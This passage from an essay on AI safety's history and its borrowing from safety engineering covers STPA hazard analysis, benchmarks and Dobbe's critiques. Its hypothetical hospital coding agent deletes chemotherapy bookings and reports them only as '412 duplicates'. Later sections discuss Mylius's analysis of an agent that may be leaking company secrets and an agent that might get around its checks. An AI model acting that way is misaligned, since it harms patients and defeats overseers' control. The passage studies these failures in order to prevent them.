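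The remark about formal verification is a considered but very brief rejection of only one of the engineers' methods. There is no comparable remark about the reliability critics. People don't cite everything they have read, and Steinhardt, at least, had heard Muehlhauser bring up safety engineering in 2013. But anyone who had read Parnas on why testing can't establish trust would have had good reason to mention him in a paper about systems that fail outside their test conditions.

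One of the paper's proposals would have benefited from the older work. When a system processes unfamiliar data, the correct answers may not be available for comparison. Researchers can sometimes still estimate its error rate by making assumptions about how errors are distributed, such as that different models make errors independently.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, are wrong equally often but less than half the time, and disagree on 18 per cent of the questions. If their errors are independent, each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. But if both are wrong on 20 per cent of the questions, and each alone is wrong on another 9 per cent, they still disagree on 18 per cent, yet each is wrong 29 per cent of the time. Knight and Leveson had found in 1985 that separately written programs fail on the same inputs far more often than independence would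 predict. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming independence, but did not cite the best-known test of that assumption in software.

### Why a trained network seemed to need a new start

The researchers had a serious technical reason for not simply adopting existing methods. A programmer can state in one sentence that a sorting program must return the same items in ascending order, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. If somebody could, there would be much less need for machine learning. Designers of image recognition systems instead use thousands of collected examples in place of a specification.

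A trained network also lacks a design that people can read. Someone checking the Therac-25's program could look for the line that tested the turntable's position and ask what would happen if the program skipped it. The code that runs a neural network may be short and correct, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single number has a function that an inspector can check.

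The same difficulty affects the aviation standard DO-178B, which requires thorough tests of a program's logic for the most critical software. A single photograph can run through almost every line of a simple network's code, so an engineer could use a handful of photographs to satisfy a rule that tests must run every line, and learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises pedestrians.

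Russell and colleagues noted that statistical theory can put an upper limit on how often a learning system will be wrong, but mostly in unrealistic settings, such as when every example is an independent sample from the same conditions. Even then, meaningful guarantees need impractical amounts of data. With ordinary testing, you would need about three million random trials without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that a network misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million. If you then retrained the network, you would have to repeat the trials.

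Machine learning researchers already had a different way to make progress, the benchmark, a shared set of test examples with a score. Amodei and colleagues suggested several experiments that fit this approach. In one, researchers would train a speech recogniser on a standard collection of recordings and then test it on noisy or accented speech. Existing systems made mistakes on such speech and were usually overconfident about them. A better system would report low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. Any laboratory could run this experiment and compare its score with everyone else's, whereas a safety engineer's analysis of one chemical plant would have given laboratories little to compete on.

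As CPSR found with simulated tests, a benchmark covers only situations that somebody thought to include. Amodei and colleagues were aware of this. They wrote that the implicit promise of most machine learning systems is "extremely brittle", since the systems are sure to perform well only if the conditions of use match those of training, which is hard to check and seldom true. Here they drew on software engineering, citing a 2014 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues on the costs of maintaining machine learning systems.

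The technical reason for a new start is a good reason not to depend on code inspection or complete proofs of correctness, but a much weaker reason to leave out the rest of safety engineering. The circuit that finally made the Therac-25 safer measured the beam and shut it off, and it would have worked just as well if a neural network had chosen the settings. Russell and colleagues also wrote that traditional software runs on a known machine, whereas AI systems operate in surroundings their designers only partly know. This proves less than it seems to, because the warning system at Thule was traditional software and its designers had not accounted for the moon.

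Parnas's argument applies more strongly to trained networks than to the programs he wrote about. He complained that SDI had no adequate specification and that nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Many networks have no written specification at all. But he concluded that people should not rely on such a system, which would have given machine learning researchers a reason to refuse some work but not much of a research programme, whereas their own definition of AI safety gave them a list of things they could try immediately.

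The definition was still in use in 2024. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, published that year, treats *Concrete Problems* as a standard starting point and introduces AI safety with the cleaning robot. It adds that software safety engineering applies partly to AI but is not sufficient alone.

### Crashes that did not fit the list

The weakness of starting from the designer's intention is clearer in real cases. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with failures in practice. Dobbe later developed this into a wider programme for bringing system safety to AI.

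In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. A researcher might call this a failure of safe exploration, since Uber was gathering experience on public roads. But Uber's managers could also have guarded against inattentive operators by reviewing their behaviour in the car, which they rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

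The human override also worked as designed in a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car's Autopilot could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky and did not brake. The driver could have overridden it at any time, as researchers on interruptible AI try to guarantee, but he was relying on the automation and did not act. Investigators found that the car did not effectively check whether drivers were paying attention. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had warned in 1984 that the power to overrule a machine would not be enough if people and machine worked badly together.

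Raji and Dobbe's medical example was IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws made patient records unavailable, so the system learned from published guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. They also described a cancer drug that regulators approved in 2018 based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Specialists revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases would not have changed the predictions of a system like Watson.

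The remaining case, Netflix, hardly counts as an accident under Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition, which requires an accident to surprise the designer. The company ran a contest to improve its film recommendations, and customers sued over the exposure of their viewing records. Raji and Dobbe pointed out that a company may know that a system harms other people and build it anyway.

They concluded that researchers should study errors in specification, construction, testing and maintenance as well as flaws in theory, base their categories on real cases, and let more people than the developers decide what counts as safe. They selected the few cases themselves, so the cases can't show how common each cause is. The five problems are still real. Tesla's software did fail on an unfamiliar sight, and software that recognised the truck would probably have prevented the crash. But a driver who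 had stopped watching the road would still have had to handle the next sight that the software didn't recognise.

### Researchers who did borrow from engineers

Some machine learning researchers drew on safety engineering from the beginning. In *Rise of Concerns About AI* (Communications of the ACM, 2015), Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft responded to public worries about superintelligence and listed five nearer-term risks: bugs, cyberattacks, machines that take instructions too literally, confusion when people and machines share control, and effects on jobs and wealth. On bugs, the first risk, they wrote that the software in autopilots and spacecraft is carefully tested and validated, and that "similar practices must be applied to AI systems".

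Dietterich and Horvitz also observed that a machine in charge of a large weapons system could be dangerous without being especially intelligent. This was a central assumption of the reliability critics. The magazine that published Dietterich and Horvitz's article had printed Parnas's essays thirty years earlier and still ran Neumann's columns, but the article's ten references include nothing by either man.

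In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney of IBM used a framework from engineering to define safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of serious harm. Risk is the average harm, weighted by the known probability of each outcome. Uncertainty remains when those probabilities are unknown. Standard training addresses only risk, because it chooses the program whose errors on the training examples are fewest or least serious on average.

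Varshney suggested borrowing the idea of a safety margin and asking how far a program could fall short of the best one available, wherever it might be used. A hospital group, for example, might have to choose between two diagnostic programs. Program A is wrong for 2 per cent of patients at city hospitals and 30 per cent at rural ones, and Program B for 5 and 8 per cent. If 95 per cent of the training examples come from cities, A's average error is 3.4 per cent and B's is just over 5, so standard training favours A. But A could be 22 percentage points worse than B at a rural hospital, while B could be only 3 points worse than A at a city one, so a group that didn't know where it would use the program should choose B.

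Varshney also adapted three other engineering strategies. The first is to remove a hazard altogether, as designers do when they keep hydrogen out of an airship. For machine learning, he proposed models that people can understand, so that they can find and remove accidental patterns. The second is to make a system fail safely, for instance by having it pass uncertain cases to a person. The third is to add safeguards around the system, such as audits and warnings.

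The usual way of passing on uncertain cases treats inputs close to the boundary between a classifier's categories as doubtful. Varshney pointed out that distance from the boundary means very little in regions where the classifier has had no training examples, citing a 2015 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost on finding a model's "unknown unknowns". A network trained on missiles and aircraft might place the moon far on the missile side, with high confidence. The argument about fixed categories that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made in 1984 therefore still partly holds, because an ordinary classifier, even one that learns from data, has to put a completely new thing into one of its categories. Varshney took the four strategies from an article by Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson on the principles of engineering safety. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) extended the framework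 to systems that act on the physical world.

Dietterich came closest to the critics' concern with institutions. His *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) began with *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which Perrow argued after Three Mile Island that catastrophes are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers then studied how some aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids avoid such catastrophes. Their staff look hard for new ways to fail, distrust simple explanations, keep watch on what is happening, practise dealing with surprises, and let anyone stop the work. The US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the accident Muehlhauser had found in Neumann's writing.

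Dietterich concluded that nobody should use AI for dangerous work where the organisation around it can't be this reliable. His example was face recognition in South Wales, where 15 police trials caught 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alarms were false. Officers in a control room might be able to check each one, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, could not. Like Parnas's and Borning's conclusions, Dietterich's accepts that some uses are wrong however good the software is on average. He also wanted AI systems to watch their human colleagues for overconfidence and to have the power to halt operations, which CPSR's writers would probably have found alarming.

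The idea also reached people concerned with human extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses Perrow, the studies of reliable organisations and Dietterich's use of them. Researchers in both lines of AI safety could therefore learn about accident research, usually through discussions of Three Mile Island, but this did not introduce them to computer scientists' criticism of SDI from the same years.

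### Measuring the separation

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the literature more systematically in *AI Safety for Everyone*, which is therefore better evidence about the field as a whole than a handful of papers. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large scholarly indexes for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from eleven influential works, including *Concrete Problems* and Russell's research priorities. They then removed papers that weren't motivated by a clear need for safe AI or that concerned only one narrow application, which left 383.

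They sorted the 383 papers by the type of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and unusual data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers about existential risk. Most of the papers presented practical algorithms, tests or analyses, and about a tenth presented theoretical algorithms with proofs. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology, because both are concerned with reliability, control and protection from attack.

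Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's evidence for this is that machine learning papers resemble engineering papers, which doesn't show that engineering influenced them. Machine learning researchers who reinvented an engineering idea would have written much the same papers. The search terms also affected the result, since a search for "robust" will find many papers about noisy data. They acknowledge that their review leaves out forums such as LessWrong and covers few unpublished papers, so it misses much of the rationalist lineage's work.

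*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, traces how effective altruism (a movement to do good by the most effective means), the study of existential risk and AI safety came together in one community. The community passed on its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Prizes and grants pay people to work on questions that funders have chosen, and newcomers learn from the forums what to read first. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed and her co-authors worked, notes that members of the community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the news site Transformer, describes how researchers built an intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's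 strengths.

This plausibly explains how a literature can remain unknown for years. If Parnas is not on the first reading list, the people who learn from that list won't put him on the next one. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they did not test this explanation for safety engineering or the critics of the 1980s.

Two newer studies measured a different gap, the one between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and reports that about 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. It counts shared authorship because citations are a noisy sign of influence. This measure suits people working at the same time, but it can't detect the influence of articles from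 1985.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to judge how far papers in each field engaged with the other. They classed 95.4 per cent of the 3,536 papers whose full text they could retrieve as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a refusal to take part in the dispute, but a paper could be classed this way simply because it never mentions the other field, and a technical paper on noisy data might have no reason to mention it. If almost all papers leave out a current field that studies the same machines, it is not surprising that they also leave out a thirty-year-old dispute about missile defence. The omission needs no special explanation such as political hostility.

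*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) checked at least 30 alignment papers in four areas against standards drawn partly from safety engineering. The papers did well at stating their limitations, but none of those on training from human feedback or on the inner workings of networks tested the worst case. If each area had only seven or eight papers, though, the sample could easily have included none that did so even if the true rate was one in four. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) surveyed alignment papers on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and found that all of them draw on methods or literature from safety-critical engineering. The separation from engineering was therefore much weaker by 2026 in at least one area, though people who write about safety cases could hardly avoid the industries that invented them.

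None of these studies counted citations of Parnas, Smith, Borning or CPSR. Four of the works above, *Concrete Problems*, Dietterich and Horvitz's article, Varshney's paper and Dietterich's note, have 206 references in total, and none is to a reliability critic. The four are not a random sample, but three come from the researchers most interested in engineering, who would have been the most likely to cite the critics. Ignorance of the critics explains this better than rejection does, because researchers who used engineers' ideas so willingly had no obvious reason to hide the critics' ideas.

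### Whether AI safety is a kind of engineering

By the 2020s, some researchers wanted to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argued against this in *What Is AI Safety?*. They accepted that boundaries between fields matter because they affect what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments consult. But they proposed that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

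They begin with the claim that AI safety is safety engineering. If this means only that both fields try to reduce harm, it adds nothing to their own definition. To add something, it must mean that work counts as AI safety only if it uses engineers' methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. But that would exclude much important work. Philosophers have asked whether capable machines would have reasons to seek power, whatever their goals, and others have proposed licences for companies that train very large models. A definition that leaves out this work does not describe the field as it is.

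They also think the definition would lead funders and officials to pass over useful research that didn't look like engineering. They are particularly worried about autonomous AI agents, for which they see no equivalent in traditional safety engineering. The shutdown problem that Steinhardt and Yudkowsky discussed in 2013 supports this view.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not dispute the milder view that AI developers should learn from safety engineers, so their argument gives nobody a reason to ignore Leveson. It is strong against a definition of AI safety based on methods. The practical half is less convincing, because they compare an engineering community with an ideal one that ranks every project purely by how much harm it would prevent, and the ideal community does better by definition. Real funders don't know in advance which projects will prevent the most harm, so they have to guess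 from training and experience. People who have spent years reading accident reports might guess better than people who haven't, in which case a narrower definition could do some good despite the work it leaves out.

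## Hazard analysis enters AI safety, 2020 to 2026

Varshney and Dietterich had borrowed particular ideas from engineers, such as the safety margin. In the 2020s other researchers tried to adopt a whole method, hazard analysis, in which engineers work out before any accident how a system could cause harm. Most of them took it from Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 and tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Her 2011 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, presented a general theory based on what she had learned from accidents. Its first criticism of traditional safety engineering is that the field confuses safety with reliability.

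### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson thinks many accidents now happen while every part works as its designers intended. On her account, a loss occurs because nothing in the system enforced a limit that the system needed. Engineers have often explained an accident as a chain of events that begins when a part breaks, which implies that the way to prevent accidents is to build better parts. Leveson thinks this was roughly right for the simpler machines of fifty years ago.

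In this theory, a controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, compares the state of something with the state it ought to be in and acts on the difference. To do this, the controller needs a picture of the current state, called a process model. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson wrote that unsafe actions most often come from a wrong process model. A pilot who doesn't realise that the aircraft has stalled won't take the steps needed to recover, and software that wrongly registers a stall can endanger the aircraft by trying to correct it.

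Her example of safe software in an unsafe system is the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance program. It worked well on Ariane 4, but engineers reused it in Ariane 5, which flew a faster path, and the rocket exploded. Nobody had enforced the constraint that the program should fly only on a rocket that moved like Ariane 4.

Leveson also wrote that formal verification can show only "the consistency of two formal models", much as Smith had argued in 1985. AI researchers therefore learned some of the reliability critics' argument through her, usually without the critics' names.

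She reported that in 40 years and hundreds of software-related accidents, she had never seen one where programmers made a mistake in carrying out correct and complete requirements. That claim depends on what counts as complete. The counter fault in the Therac-25 looks like an ordinary coding error, unless the requirements should have ruled it out. She also wrote that almost every accident she had studied had been judged impossible in the system's risk assessment. That is a good reason to distrust such assessments, but studying only accidents leaves out the systems whose assessments were right.

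### A coding agent at a hospital

Leveson's method for finding missing limits is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Mylius sets out its four steps in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). A hospital could, for example, apply them to a coding agent, a language model that can write programs, run them and act on the results. The agent in this example maintains the hospital's scheduling software, takes tasks from a developer and can write to the live list of appointments.

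The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the people affected won't accept. At the hospital, these include harm to a patient whose treatment comes too late and the exposure of private medical details. The analysts then identify hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. One hazard is that a patient due for treatment has no booking and no member of staff knows. A relative might phone the ward and prevent the harm, but the analysts can't control that, so they don't count on it. They then reverse the hazard to get a constraint: every treatment a doctor has ordered must have a booking, or somebody on the staff must know that it doesn't.

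Next they map who directs whom and what feedback each one gets. Managers set the developer's targets. The developer gives the agent tasks and approves its changes, the agent alters the software, and the software shows clerks and nurses which patients to expect. For feedback, the agent gets test results, the developer gets the agent's summary, and the clerks get complaints. The map already shows a gap in this feedback. Clerks hear from patients who turn up at the wrong time, but if a booking vanishes, nobody complains until a patient misses a treatment, and perhaps not even then.

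In the third step, the analysts take each action on the map and ask how it could be unsafe in four different ways. Here are the answers for one action, the agent's changes to the live list:

| How the action is unsafe | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The agent notices a fault that drops bookings but leaves it alone, because nobody gave it that task |
| It happens and creates a hazard | The agent deletes bookings that look like duplicates but are separate treatments |
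| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent updates the list at nine on Monday morning and overwrites bookings that clerks are making |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent stops halfway through moving bookings to a new format, and half of them disappear from the ward's screens |

They do the same for people. The developer's approval is unsafe if it covers deletions the developer hasn't seen, or if it comes two days late for an urgent repair.

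The last step is to write scenarios that explain why an unsafe action might happen. Suppose clerks complain about duplicate bookings and the developer asks the agent to remove them. The agent writes a rule that two bookings are duplicates if they have the same patient, clinic and day. It finds 412 pairs and prepares to delete the later booking in each. In 400 pairs, the later booking is a duplicate. In the other 12, the patient has a blood test in the morning and chemotherapy in the afternoon, both at the cancer clinic, so the agent would delete the chemotherapy. The software passes its tests because the test data includes no patient like this. The agent reports that it has found 412 duplicates. The developer, who has 60 changes to approve that day, approves this one, and the 12 patients have their blood tests but miss their chemotherapy.

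The agent did what the developer asked, the tests ran correctly and the developer followed the hospital's procedure. A more careful agent might have asked what counts as a duplicate, and the analysts could demand a better rule, but that would prevent only this mistake. The analysts could use the constraint to design a broader safeguard, a separate program that the agent can't alter. The program would compare the appointment list with the doctors' orders before and after every change, and hold back any change that leaves an ordered treatment without a booking. It would stop the deletions and the half-finished move, and catch the overwritten bookings soon afterwards, even if its author had thought of none of these errors. The hospital could also stop the agent from deleting bookings and let it only mark them for a clerk.

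### What a benchmark would not reveal

A typical coding benchmark gives a model program files and a description of a fault, then counts how often the model's repair passes a set of tests. The hospital would want to know this score, because an agent that often writes broken code is no use to it. But the rule about duplicates would pass the tests unless the test writers had thought of patients with two treatments in a day.

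Testing the model alone would miss other hazards, because they depend on how the hospital works. Nobody hears about vanished bookings, clerks are busy at nine on Monday, and the developer has many changes to approve. At five minutes each, 60 approvals take five hours, so the developer will probably start to skim. A better agent could make this worse by producing more changes. The same agent might be quite safe at a hospital where nurses check the list against the doctors' orders every evening.

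Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, worked through a similar case, an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Doshi and colleagues listed everyone affected and what each values, such as privacy or prompt notice of changes, and turned these values into losses. They derived two exact rules from the losses. No email may contain details that are private from its recipient, and every change to an event must be followed by an email to all attendees.

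They wanted a separate program to check each action before the agent carried it out. The program would block some actions, require others, allow harmless ones and ask the user about the rest. This would avoid constant requests for approval, which people soon learn to click through. To test the idea, they described the agent and its tools in Alloy, a logical language whose software searches every sequence of steps up to a certain length. The software quickly found sequences that leaked private information, but found none once the checking program's rules were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings under those rules.

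The result applies to the Alloy description, not to a working agent, and it depends on labels that mark which information is private. If a calendar labels the title of a medical appointment as public, the rules allow the title to leak.

### Dobbe's seven lessons

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who had also compared *Concrete Problems* with real accidents, made the fullest case for applying Leveson's work to AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe took seven lessons from Leveson's book and explained what each implied for AI.

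| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's consequence for AI |
|---|---|
| A system can be reliable without being safe, and safe without being reliable | Look for hazards in the whole system, not just the model |
| Chains of events can't explain accidents that involve a whole organisation | Put limits on people and institutions as well as on software |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Write down what a system must know and be able to do to stay safe |
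| Operators' errors come from the conditions they work in | Keep designers, operators and the people affected from forming conflicting ideas of how the system works |
| Reliable software can still be unsafe | Include the software's suppliers in the hazard analysis |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Use audits, investigations and reports to notice the drift |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Let people report problems without fear |

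The lesson about drift would apply to the hospital's developer. If a month of quick approvals does no visible harm, the developer will probably approve changes even faster the next month.

Dobbe's most serious example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of software that classified people by risk. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes. Dobbe argued that the process model left out what a false accusation does to a family. If the designers had included it, they would have seen the need for a proper way to appeal. With a more accurate classifier, the authorities would have accused fewer innocent families, but those still accused would have been no better off.

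He conceded that it would be naive to expect these methods to transfer easily, because AI systems are so flexible that a good process model for them is hard to write. He thought the analysis might at least show people when not to use AI. Parnas and Dietterich had also concluded that people should do without some systems.

Dobbe was blunter three years later. In January 2025, 96 experts published the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned survey of the risks of general-purpose AI. It defined an AI system's safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, replied within about a week that this was reliability under another name. Face recognition can work perfectly and still do great harm when people use it to persecute a minority. By contrast, a weather forecast can be wrong without making a flight unsafe, because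 pilots get new measurements on the way and know how to handle sudden changes. Dobbe welcomed the report's short discussion of system safety but noted that its summary left this out.

Dobbe also applied Leveson's phrase "the curse of flexibility" to general-purpose AI. Software has none of the physical limits that steel places on an engineer, so people keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should and shouldn't do. He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that simpler models would often be better where lives are at stake.

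His complaint about the definition is sound, and the hospital's twelve missing treatments illustrate it, since nothing the agent wrote was harmful on its face. But the word "oxymoron" goes too far. His own weather forecast example shows that a safe system can contain an unreliable part, and there is no obvious reason that part couldn't be a general-purpose model with a narrow job and firm limits. His argument does show that a company can't sensibly declare a model safe for every use its customers might find.

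The older way of thinking persisted in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. Its safety chapter starts from safety engineering, but still defines accident risks by whether an AI does something its designers didn't intend.

### Trials of the methods

By 2022, OpenAI had tried a hazard analysis on Codex, a language model that wrote programs. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) used an older kind of analysis instead of STPA, ranking hazards by severity and likelihood. Engineers usually know roughly what their machine can do before they analyze its hazards, but nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested its abilities first. Codex handled two or three related variables fairly well, struggled with four, and failed at programs in which several processes run at once.

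The team then defined four kinds of loss, including discrimination and errors of judgement that affect people's lives. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Code that builds in bias against some group received a 2B, a rating that requires operations to stop immediately. With controls such as usage policies and blocked outputs, the team expected the rating to fall to 2C, at which senior managers decide whether to accept the risk.

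The possibility that someone would use Codex to help build a weapons system scored 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could only manage small, tightly specified tasks. That grade was acceptable after management review, but if the same hazard became occasional, it would score 1C and operations would have to stop. The rating therefore depended on Codex's limited abilities, and by 2026 agents could do far larger programming jobs. Khlaaf and colleagues foresaw this and recommended testing the model's capabilities repeatedly. Their analysis is good evidence that an AI company can do this kind of work, but they published only a sample of the hazards and did not compare their list with later incidents.

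In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about what they thought of the methods. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, and all the participants had jobs that involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining STPA, with a surgical technique as the example, and another five explaining failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list and score the ways each part could fail. The participants then talked through how they would apply each method to a system they had already assessed.

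They strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to work that was often improvised. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose. But they didn't see how either method would work for a system with no defined use, such as a large language model, and they had trouble imagining how to draw STPA's map for the inside of a model. They also thought their companies would resist, because product teams earn credit for launching products and a hazard analysis can delay a launch.

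These were first impressions from people with no training in safety engineering, so the interviews can't show whether STPA finds more hazards than other methods. The participants were also unusually likely to approve, since their jobs already involved thinking about harm. In an earlier, less encouraging study, Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight participants and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning, though tools of this kind were needed.

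Mylius made an early attempt to apply STPA to the kind of danger that most worries people in AI safety. He started from a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and may be trying to leak the company's secrets. He mapped the agent, the programs and people watching it, and the teams above them, then wrote scenarios for four of the unsafe actions he found.

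Several of the causes in Mylius's scenarios had little to do with the model. For example, security staff might detect a leak but lack the authority to shut the system down while managers wanted a project finished. A safeguard might also fail unnoticed because nothing reported whether it had worked. People who think mainly about the agent's abilities could easily miss both. But the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, Mylius had no inside information from a company, and he accepted that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. His study shows that STPA can handle an agent that may be working against its owners, but not how much an AI company would gain from using it.

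The best evidence that STPA has practical value in software comes from Google, which tried it on the reliability of its services. Mylius reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects, and that fixing them in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a small effort for a company of Google's size. However, the engineers already knew which incidents had happened when they judged what the fixes would have prevented.

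### Hendrycks and the research on existential risk

Dobbe and Rismani came to AI from outside the communities that worry most about human extinction, while Dan Hendrycks worked within them. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), he and his colleagues divided research into helping systems withstand danger, detecting danger, alignment, and work on the wider system around an AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika connected this plan to safety engineering in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They complained that research on existential risk lacked a grounded discussion of risk, and they proposed using engineers' concepts to provide one.

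One concept from hazard analysis splits risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A chemical plant can reduce these, respectively, by using less dangerous chemicals, moving away from the town or giving its workers protective clothing. Under this scheme, alignment reduces the hazard by making the AI itself less dangerous, better detection reduces exposure, and sturdier systems reduce vulnerability. An added fourth term, the ability to cope afterwards, might be zero if people lost control of a powerful AI.

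They also adopted principles of safe design. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the powers its task requires. At the hospital, the agent would not have the power to delete bookings. Another principle is separating duties so that nobody can misuse a system alone.

They borrowed Leveson's map of control, which runs from a system's operators up to its regulators, and her view that accidents rarely have a single root cause. They concluded that a researcher shouldn't have to show that a project prevents one particular disaster. Work that improves an organisation's attitude to safety, or makes safety features cheaper, might do more good indirectly. This is plausible, but it makes almost any project easier to justify, because an indirect benefit is hard to disprove.

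Their use of "nines of reliability" fits less well with Leveson's work. A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99.99 per cent has four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times rarer. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, humanity would last about 100 years on average, and one more nine would make that about 1,000. This arithmetic is right if success means that humanity survives, but researchers can't measure that. They can measure how often a model passes a test, and Leveson's main warning is that people mistake this kind of number for safety.

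Hendrycks repeatedly drew on safety engineering. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, cites Leveson's book, Perrow's *Normal Accidents* and official reports on Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. His textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), recommends Leveson and Perrow as further reading and gives safety engineering a whole chapter, whereas *Concrete Problems* had given it one paragraph. So ignorance of the discipline is a poor explanation for any neglect after about 2021, at least among people who followed Hendrycks's work. But he adopted its vocabulary and principles much more than its procedures. The worksheet he proposed with Mazeika is for judging how a research paper affects existential risk, not for finding the hazards of a particular system.

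### Whether anybody can foresee the unsafe actions

STPA depends on people who can say when an action would be unsafe. At the hospital, those people need to understand appointments. A general-purpose model might write software, advise someone who is grieving and draft a contract, and nobody can list everything it might do wrong. For this reason, Doshi and colleagues deliberately limited their work to agents with one task.

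The best reply is that analysts need only a list of unacceptable outcomes, which is far shorter than a list of every right or wrong action. At Thule, a longer list of objects in the sky might still have left out the moon, but anybody could have written down the hazard that officers believe in an attack that isn't happening. Guarding against that hazard requires checking a second, different kind of sensor before anyone acts, whatever caused the alarm. The hospital's program that compares bookings with doctors' orders works the same way.

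The reply is strong where someone can observe the outcome and something can still block it. It is weaker for a model that gives bad advice, because no program can check whether the widow has made a decision she will regret. Neither the company that trains the model nor the hospital can do the whole analysis alone. The company can write down "no patient dies for lack of treatment" but doesn't know about the cancer clinic, and the hospital doesn't know the model. A capable agent might also look for a way around the check, which raises again the shutdown button problem that Yudkowsky and Steinhardt discussed in 2013. STPA can list that scenario, but it can't supply a safeguard that the agent is unable to defeat.

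AI might be able to foresee some hazards itself. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which language models carry out STPA. For each action on the map, the program creates a blank for each of the four ways the action could be unsafe. The model must fill in every blank or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip any. Models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system.

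The team also had the tool analyse itself, since a tool that invents a safety standard or loses its records is a hazard. They had drawn up 29 principles for such tools, 21 on the content of an analysis and eight on matters such as record-keeping. Working from the tool's design, a pair of leading models arrived at 18 of the 21 and all eight, while a weaker pair arrived at 12 and three. Stronger models seem better at this work, but the team had written the principles and used a program to search for matching words, so the test measures agreement with the team rather than success at finding real dangers. The blanks also come from the map, so if nobody, human or machine, puts the clerks on it, there will be no blank for what happens when the clerks are busy.

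Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, answered a related objection, that methods for today's systems can't cope with superintelligence. She wrote that safety engineering has always advanced step by step, as aircraft inspections did over decades of learning from failures. This is a good reason to start now, but it won't persuade anyone who expects the first serious failure to leave no chance to learn from it. Hazard analysis addresses that worry better than accident investigation does, because engineers can do it before anything goes wrong.

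### Doubts inside AI organisations

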